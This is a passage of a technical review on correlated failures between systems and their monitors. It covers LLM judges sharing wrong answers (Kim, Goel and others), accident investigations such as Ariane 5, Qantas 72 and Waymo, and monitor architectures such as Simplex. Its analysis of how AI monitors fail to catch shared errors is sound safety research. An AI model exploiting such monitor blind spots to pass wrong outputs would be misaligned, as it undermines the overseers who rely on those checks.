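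*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more success. One model generated twelve candidate answers to each problem, and the paper compared several ways of choosing between them. Choosing by agreement across different models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points, and also beat using a single model as a verifier. The paper attributes this to the models having less correlated errors, but its formula includes an error floor that the jury can't remove. The result is compatible with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues if the candidates include a right answer and the jurors' errors are spread across different wrong answers.

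### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The largest measurements of shared errors come from public leaderboards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

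On average, the answers matched 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. These chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four.

Some pairs were almost copies. Two Meta models, one built on a language-only model related to the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions they both missed. For a Google model and one from another company, Writer, the figure was 99.87%, so using both for diversity would have added almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

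Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which characteristics go with matching errors. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of matching, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. The regression predicts a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds only 2 points. Using two strong models from different companies is therefore less of a safeguard against shared errors than it may appear.

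The random baseline is too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers and two others attract 15% each. When two models that chose independently with these probabilities were both wrong, they would give the same answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 54% of the time, not the 33% expected if the options were equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing agreement with how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that models also favour options in certain positions. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models using a baseline that allows for each model's tendencies, but the sample was too small to settle how much agreement remained beyond that baseline.

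A better baseline would help explain why models make the same errors, but it would not make those errors easier to detect. The check fails when the answering model and the judge both favor the same wrong option, whether because the option is tempting or because their training shared a flaw.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge explains the agreement. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by a request to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a κ of up to 0.35. (This κ measures agreement between the choices themselves, not whether they are right.) The researchers infer that the models have common tendencies built into their weights. Those tendencies could be shallow, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, so the test is weak evidence about how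 models come to share errors on real questions.

### A measure of similarity that counts different mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency, a measure from Geirhos and colleagues, to language models. Unlike error consistency, their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two models' different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

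For one question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. For the agreement expected by chance, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option. If every question has *m* options,

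c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The last line has the same form as error consistency, so 0 again means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always putting all their probability on one option. Each is wrong on 20 questions. Both are wrong on 14, and their wrong answers match on 10 of those. Both are right on 74 questions, so c_obs is 0.84. Since c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653, CAPA is about 0.54. Error consistency is higher, at 0.63, because it also counts as agreement the four questions where the models gave different wrong answers. The difference matters for a monitor that compares the two answers, because the monitor would detect those four errors.

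Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts against the explanation that strong models fail only on the hardest questions, where everyone makes the same mistake. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend.

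### Judges that share the error

A technician might ask a language model whether the factory press is safe to reach into once the power is off, and be told that it is. That answer is wrong, because hydraulic pressure can remain in the system and move the press. The judge works out its own answer and compares the two. If the judge learned the same error in training, the answers match and it approves.

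Suppose the model and the judge answer the same 1,000 questions and each get 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 60, and on 45 of those they give the same wrong answer. The table compares this judge with one whose errors are independent of the model's and which gives the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong.

| | Judge with shared errors | Judge with independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
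| Wrong answers approved | 45 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 55 | 97 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 | 90 |

Both judges are right 90% of the time, but the first judge approves fifteen times as many wrong answers as the second. It still looks better in daily use because it raises fewer than half as many false alarms. It approves 905 answers, so an engineer who used it to measure the first model's accuracy would get 90.5%, close to the true 90%, and would see no sign of a problem.

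Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers, instead of the answer key, to grade other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underestimated the accuracy of better models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that give a verdict directly. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each judge was to each model.

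Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Much of that correlation could arise because accurate models resemble a good judge and also deserve high scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that accuracy explains. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. The lowest was for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger judges, and the highest were for smaller ones. The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, researchers would need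 to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

Exam questions also differ from safety decisions. A monitor may have to decide whether an action is safe without a list of possible answers, and dangerous actions may be much rarer than wrong exam answers. Some decisions may be easier to check than to make, which would help the monitor. The models that Kim and Goel and their colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

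### Results from newer models

More recent measurements show similar dependence among leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard test for this task. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models from Google. If two judges with a correlation of 0.42 were each wrong on 10% of response pairs, both would be wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. On the pairs they both got wrong, they would always agree, because each pair has only one wrong choice.

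Adding judges does little to change this. By a standard formula, the average of *k* votes with correlation *r* is as informative as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Six leading judges in the same experiment had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they are about as informative as 1.9 independent judges.

The most encouraging result in the experiment was a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a judge whose weights are public. But the public models were less accurate on RewardBench and would reject more good responses, like the simpler network that Doran and Reif used to check handwritten digits. The paper also reports tests of judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs for training models to be safe. Judging these pairs is closer to a monitor's work. The leading models lost most of their accuracy advantage on this set, and the average correlation among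 the six judges was still 0.41.

Language models share errors in forecasting as well as on tests with fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from the events, since two sensible forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance will be off by the same amount in the same direction. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures include this effect too.

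Leading models still disagree about many things. Lenz Research asked five of them to rate 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. At least two models gave different ratings on 63% of the claims. This is a company's own study, and disagreement on a fine scale does not show how often the models were wrong together. It does suggest that a monitor that stopped work whenever models disagreed would stop it often.

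### When the judges read the same evidence

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same wrong information. Suppose three models from three companies each read the maintenance log to decide whether the press may restart. If a technician has recorded that the guard is back in place when it is still on the floor, all three will probably approve. Better reasoning would not help, because restarting would be the right decision if the log were correct.

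He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, argue that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models. They extend the 3*f* + 1 rule that deVadoss and Artzt borrowed from distributed computing by adding a number *e*, the most channels that might follow the protocol correctly but still approve the same invalid action. A sufficient number of channels is then

N ≥ 3(f + e) + 1

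A system with one faulty channel needs four channels, but it needs thirteen if three more could be misled together, provided that the added channels do not raise *e*. Channels that all read the same log do raise it, so the number required grows faster than the engineer can add channels. He and Yu present this as theory and propose a way to estimate *e*, but they have not measured it.

In a preprint on approving payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors reading the same evidence failed together and that it helped to add a rule engine, a conventional program that compares the fields of records.

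## What accidents and service records show

In the experiments, researchers chose the inputs and counted every failure. Accident investigators have no such counts, but they examine things the experiments leave out, such as the rules for switching to a backup and the people who respond to its alarms. Several investigations describe backups that failed along with the channel they were meant to replace. The shared cause was sometimes a program, sometimes a rule that every unit followed, and sometimes a service that all the units depended on.

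### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, measured the rocket's attitude and movements for the on-board computer that steered it. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the computer could switch over at once if the first failed. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, concludes that both units failed because the same value was too large for their software.

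The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it, apparently because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 moved much faster horizontally than Ariane 4 early in flight, so the value exceeded that limit.

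1. About 36.7 seconds into the sequence, the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut down its processor.
2. In the next data cycle (each lasted 72 milliseconds), the active unit did the same.
3. The on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements, and the computer used this as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits.
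4. At about 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the forces tore off its boosters. This triggered the self-destruct system.

Neither unit had broken. The board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken processor and using its backup makes sense, so the specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception, an error that interrupts a program. But this exception came from a flaw in both copies, so both shut down. If the units had ignored the failed conversion, they could probably have kept measuring the rocket's attitude, because nothing in flight depended on the result. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

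Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that these values could not grow too large. Lions and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. Testing a single unit with simulated data for the planned flight would have exposed the flaw, but the full flight simulations used other software in place of the units.

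The flaw resembles a gap in a network's training data, since both of Ariane's units had to handle a value outside the range their designers had prepared for. But the units detected the error and reported a failure, which the steering network and its copy would not do.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Much of the trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that monitored its grid with several servers and one backup. If a server failed, its programs moved to the backup automatically. The timeline below comes from *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

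| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and soon afterwards the alarm program stalls |
| 14:27 | A major line, Star–South Canton, disconnects and reconnects, but no alarm sounds |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and its programs move to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | Another major line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the first server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
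| 15:32 | A further line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton, which has touched a tree three times, fails for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| About 16:06 | Failures begin to cascade across the grid |

The backup failed because the alarm program moved onto it while still stalled. The Register (2004) reports that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Tandem's paired computers tolerated many errors that depended on a machine's state, but FirstEnergy's backup took over the program's state as well as its code. Restarting the server did not clear the fault either. FirstEnergy and the software's supplier concluded that evening that only restarting the whole system would have worked. The task force was less certain why the first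 server had failed, and suspected the stalled program, a build-up of data for remote terminals, or both.

The first three lines were each carrying less power than their limits. They failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them, not because of the computers. But without alarms, the operators did not know they needed to act. No alarm warned them that the alarm program had failed, so they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

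Other organisations had independent evidence. American Electric Power, a neighbouring company with its own instruments on some of the same lines, telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report what had happened to the Star–South Canton line. The FirstEnergy operator, whose system showed no such event, dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

The regional grid coordinator, MISO, also had separate software that could have warned of the danger, but it was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgot to switch them back on. When the runs resumed, the software still lacked the correct status of one line. These faults had nothing to do with FirstEnergy's servers, so they coincided by chance and were not a common-mode failure. Neither check relied on the same evidence as FirstEnergy's alarms, but one was out of service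 and nobody acted on the other.

### Fleets of identical vehicles

The vehicles in an automated fleet normally all run copies of the same software. They are not spares for one another, because each makes its own journey, but if one car fails in a situation, any other that encounters it will probably fail too.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), one of the company's driverless cars approached from behind and hit the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) explained that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the truck and pickup kept pointing in different directions.

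Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within a few minutes, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if their failures were independent. Because both cars ran the same driving software, a second collision was likely once another car approached the pickup in much the same way. That software was the shared cause, but it is unclear whether the part that failed was a learned model, because Waymo told the regulator only that the prediction was wrong.

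All 444 vehicles with this software had the defect. Waymo began updating them on 20 December, and NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, lists all of them as repaired by 12 January. One correction can fix every copy, which is an advantage of a uniform fleet. But a faulty update could also reach every car, unless the company tested it on a few first.

Two years later, Waymo's cars failed together for a different reason. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights and others in the middle of junctions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the company had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks.

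Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars drove through more than 7,000 of them that day. But cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The outage made many cars do this at once, which created a backlog, and some waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

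A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 10 arrive each minute, and staff answer each almost at once. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request is behind 200 others and waits five minutes.

According to Waymo, the shared causes were a rule that made every car request confirmation in similar situations and a service that all the cars relied on for the answer. The company says the driving model had not misread the lights. Disrupted phone networks may also have contributed, since a car needs a connection to send a request.

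A person judges a junction very differently from the driving software, so the two may seldom make the same mistake. But the whole fleet relied on one service for this check, and it ran out of capacity just when many cars needed it. The fallback, stopping, had a similar weakness. It is often safe for one uncertain car, but many stopped cars can block the streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and warns against treating each vehicle as independent. Axios points out that after an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary cars could obstruct emergency crews.

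Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also leaves more decisions to the software that all the cars share.

### Airbus computers and Qantas flight 72

Airliners have a service record for redundant channels that engineers deliberately made different from each other. Such a difference kept the A320 with the failed air conditioning under control.

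The larger Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the two types differ in both hardware and software. Within each computer, as on the A320, a monitoring channel checks a command channel. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification.

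On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft had three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings can stall, so the computers push the nose down. One unit had begun to send short spikes of wrong data while the other two worked normally, a fault that a vote among three units is meant to handle.

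For most measurements, the primary computers used the median of the three values, which would have ignored the spikes. They used a different rule for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the more accurate sensor on the left. To reduce this common-mode error, the rule took the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with three further provisions:

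- If either value was too far from the median of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the deviation lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they used the new average once without comparing it with the median.

The computers did not reject a unit for a spike shorter than one second, and they accepted another spike as valid if it was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation where unit 1 sent a spike of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 sent a correct value of 2.3 degrees. The computers averaged the two values to about 26 degrees, so they moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to lower the nose.

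The monitoring channel applied the same rule, so it accepted the spike too. It detected a mismatch with the command channel, but only because the two channels' clocks were not synchronised. The system then transferred control of the elevators from the first primary computer to another, which used the same rule. Less than three minutes later, more spikes arrived and the aircraft pitched down again. A secondary computer took over the elevators only after this second pitch-down.

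Programs from separate teams accepted the same wrong data, which suggests that the flaw was in the specification they shared. These teams probably did what the specification required, unlike many of Knight and Leveson's students, who made mistakes of their own. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had not revealed the flaw, and the ATSB found that Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus has since redesigned the rule so that wrong data from a single unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*.

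### Why these records give no rate of joint failure

Qantas 72 is the only known case in which this flaw made an A330 or the related A340 pitch down, in over 28 million flight hours. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the ATSB judged acceptable under the certification rules for a hazardous, but not catastrophic, failure. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It also covers only this flaw, not the other ways dissimilar computers might fail together.

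To calculate a beta factor, engineers need to know how often one channel failed and how often the others failed with it. Accident reports mostly cover the joint failures. Suppose servers like FirstEnergy's fail 1,000 times across an industry, and the backup also fails in 20 of those cases. Beta is 0.02, but someone who reads only accident reports will find some of the 20 joint failures and few if any of the 980 cases where the backup worked, because those seldom lead to an investigation. The Qantas 72 investigation is a partial exception. It found two other occasions, in 2006 and December 2008, when a data unit of the same type sent similar spikes without causing a pitch-down. But three occasions are too few for a useful estimate.

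Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic lights is not enough to calculate a failure rate either. That would also require the number of requests for confirmation and the number of cars that got stuck. Even then, the stoppages would count as one event rather than many independent ones, because they all came from one power cut.

The Boeing 777's flight control computers, like those on an Airbus, use different processors, but less of their software differs. A coding error could therefore reach more of the 777's channels, while a flaw in a shared specification could affect separately written programs on either aircraft. Comparing the two service records would not show how much Airbus's extra software diversity improves safety, because the aircraft also differ in their sensors and control rules, and accidents like Qantas 72 are too rare.

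A good record also applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. The inertial reference software worked well on Ariane 4, but it would have failed a test using simulated data for Ariane 5's planned flight. More successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed this. A learned model's operating conditions can change even when no one redesigns the vehicle, for example when a city installs a new kind of traffic light. Retraining changes the model itself, so a fleet's record from before an update is only indirect evidence about the updated software.

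## What must differ between a model and its monitor

Service records rarely show in advance which failures two channels will share, so engineers also look for shared causes in the design. They list what both channels depend on and ask what would happen if each item were wrong. For a learned model and its monitor, the list includes their input, training data, method, specification, computing hardware and developers, and their power to act on a decision.

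### What two channels can share

If both channels use the same camera image, low sun or an unfamiliar scene can mislead both. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how nuclear engineers commonly use functional diversity, in which different channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Functional diversity gives less protection if one faulty program processes all the signals. Littlewood and Rushby take the Qantas 72 accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in systems whose channels otherwise differ.

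Networks trained on the same images share the gaps in those images and the mistakes in their labels. Training each network on separately collected images, labelled under different instructions, removes some of these shared errors. A conventional program has no training set because, as Delseny and colleagues put it, its behaviour comes mainly from instructions and not from data. But engineers may still choose its settings using the images used to train the network. A braking threshold tuned on footage of dry summers has the same gap as a network trained on it.

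Two channels can also lose some of their diversity after installation. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe a neural network that classified computer-network sessions as harmless or as attacks. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. If a monitor misses the same cases, an update that raises average accuracy can create new joint failures. Bloomfield and colleagues did not study how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to test the pair again after every update.

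Differences in method matter most when they change the information a channel relies on. In the image experiments, networks with different architectures still made many of the same errors. A rule based on the timing of radar echoes does not use lane markings, so misleading markings have no effect on it.

A flaw in a shared specification can defeat channels that differ in everything else, as it did on Qantas 72. Littlewood and Rushby therefore see little benefit in checking a component against its own requirements. They argue that critical aircraft software usually meets its requirements and that the fault is often in the requirements. They would take the property to monitor from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe enough.

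A model and monitor on one computer share its processor, memory and power supply, and a crash in the model's software can stop the monitor too. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, sets three conditions for a system in which a simple component backs up a complex one. The simple component must be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, always run on time, and work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. One of his projects puts the simple component on a chip that engineers configure as a circuit, where faults in the operating system can't reach it.

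Developers can bring the same misunderstanding to both channels. Separate teams reduce this risk, although students at universities 3,000 miles apart made related mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. For learned models, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that one team develop the model and another test it.

Finally, a monitor must be able to act independently of the system it checks. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used the one it rated healthier, which could not deliver its commands to the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed that warning unless both control computers had failed.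 Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. The monitor had independent evidence of the problem, but its warning depended on the status of the computers it was meant to check.

Two channels can also share the equipment that carries out their decisions. If both stop a vehicle through the same brake valve, both fail when the valve jams. A reactor can avoid this by having one channel drop the control rods and the other add a neutron absorber.

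### Four monitors for the steering network

The table applies this list to four candidate monitors for the steering network. It leaves out hardware and power to act, because each monitor could have its own computer and connection to the brakes.

| Shared with the steering network | Copy | Retrained network | Network on a lidar | Braking rule on a radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera image | Yes | Yes | No | No |
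| Training data and labels | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the labels | No |
| Method | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Developers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not necessarily |

If the vehicle again reaches the road works where the scars of old lane markings are brighter than the new paint, the copy computes the same wrong angle. The retrained network probably computes a similar one, because it learned from the same images, which contained no road works.

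The lidar network has a better chance because lidar supplies its own light, so low sun matters less. But lidar also records how strongly a surface reflects, so the scars may still stand out. Engineers might also have copied the network's labels from matching camera images. Any tar seam that an annotator marked as a lane line in a camera image would then have the same wrong label in the lidar data.

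The radar rule measures the distance to objects along the path that the steering angle would produce, and brakes if the vehicle is running out of room to stop. It does not need to locate the lane, and the barrier returns an echo whatever the markings look like, so the rule can prevent this collision.

The rule covers only one hazard, however. A ditch or an empty oncoming lane may return no echo, so the network could steer into either without triggering the brakes. Engineers would need further monitors for other hazards, such as one that compares the vehicle's position with a map of the road. The rule can also be wrong. If its designers excluded stationary objects so that the vehicle would not brake for road signs, the rule will not trigger braking for the barrier either.

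### Asking an easier question

The copy, the retrained network and the lidar network all have to compute a steering angle. The radar rule only has to check whether the vehicle can still stop if it follows the network's output angle. This check is easier to perform, so the program for it can be much shorter and easier to analyse.

A monitor that checks only for a safe path also avoids a problem with comparing two networks' answers. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide, otherwise empty road, and one network steers around it to the left while the other steers to the right. Both answers are correct, but a comparison would stop the vehicle because they differ, and averaging the two angles would drive it into the box. The monitor would accept either angle.

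Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but cannot prove it for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program safely if a small, verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that each item in the finished list is in order relative to the next. If the fast program produces a wrong order or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct however the fast program works, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

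There is often no way to check whether a vehicle's steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead, and to accept it if it leaves the machine in a state that a simpler controller can still handle. According to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argues that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

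### The Simplex architecture

The design Sha described in that paper is called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which controller to use. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. In an early prototype, a cart moved back and forth to balance a rod, and developers could upload untested control programs while it ran. The simple controller took over if the rod began to tip too far.

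In the steering vehicle, the complex controller would be the neural network. The system would repeat these steps several times a second:

1. Sensors measure the vehicle's position, speed and surroundings.
2. The network proposes a steering angle, and the simple controller computes its own command.
3. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in at the next check if it followed the network's command.
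4. If the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the monitor lets the network's command through.
5. If it could not, the monitor uses the simple controller's command instead.
6. When the vehicle is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the network, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

The states that pass the test in step 4 form the safe region. A state can be outside this region before anything has gone wrong. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), written under Sha's supervision, gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car has not hit anything, but it will in one second. Crenshaw therefore uses two limits. On a track with walls, for example, the car must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the walls,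 but the complex controller may drive only while the distance is at least 0.75 metres. The extra 0.25 metres gives the simple controller room to take over.

The steering vehicle shows how little time there can be. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a barrier 2 metres to its left, and the network turns the wheels 3 degrees to the left. If the axles are 2.8 metres apart, the vehicle will reach the barrier after about 15 metres. Suppose also that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second. It needs

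stopping distance = speed · delay + speed² / (2 · deceleration) = 10 · 0.3 + 10² / (2 · 6) ≈ 11.3 metres

The monitor must intervene within about 3 metres, or a third of a second. At 15 metres per second, stopping takes about 23 metres, so braking cannot prevent the collision once the wheels have turned. The monitor must instead either reject the steering angle before it takes effect or limit the vehicle's speed beside barriers.

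Shielding means rejecting or changing single commands while leaving the complex controller in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes it from switching to another controller. For example, a shield could reduce a commanded angle from 3 degrees to 1 and leave the network in control.

Calculating the safe region is often the hardest part. The simplest monitors use formulas that engineers derive in advance, and look only one step ahead. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that these checks need little computing power but can be too cautious. Other monitors use more computing power to calculate, during operation, which states the machine could reach. If the calculation does not finish in time, some designs fall back on a stored sequence of safe commands.

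The Boeing 777 uses the same principle on a larger scale. According to Sha, the aircraft's normal flight controller is complex and optimised for many conditions, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the flight conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

A Simplex monitor still depends on correct measurements. Crenshaw points out that the early prototype could not have kept the rod upright with a faulty sensor. In her laboratory, a camera tracked model cars that sometimes collided because the software got their locations wrong. She changed the system so that it also reported the uncertainty in each location, and the cars stopped when the uncertainty was too high.

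### A monitor that may be perfect

When both channels are complex, the probability that they fail together depends on the covariance of their difficulties, which engineers can seldom measure. Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers don't need to measure it if the second channel is very simple.

Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have been possible to claim that its design had no faults.

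Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They assign a probability p_B that a channel is not perfect, because nobody can be certain that it is. The main channel's probability of failure on demand is p_A.

1. If the second channel is perfect, the system does not fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the main channel fails.
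3. The system can then fail only if the main channel fails on this demand and the second channel is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of the second channel and does not vary from demand to demand. Once p_A is known, learning that the second channel is imperfect does not change the chance that the main channel fails on this demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B

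If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the second channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails with a probability of at most 10⁻³ · 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This figure, like the average for pairs of versions, may not describe the system that engineers install. About 99 in 100 such second channels would prevent every failure, but a flawed one might prevent none.

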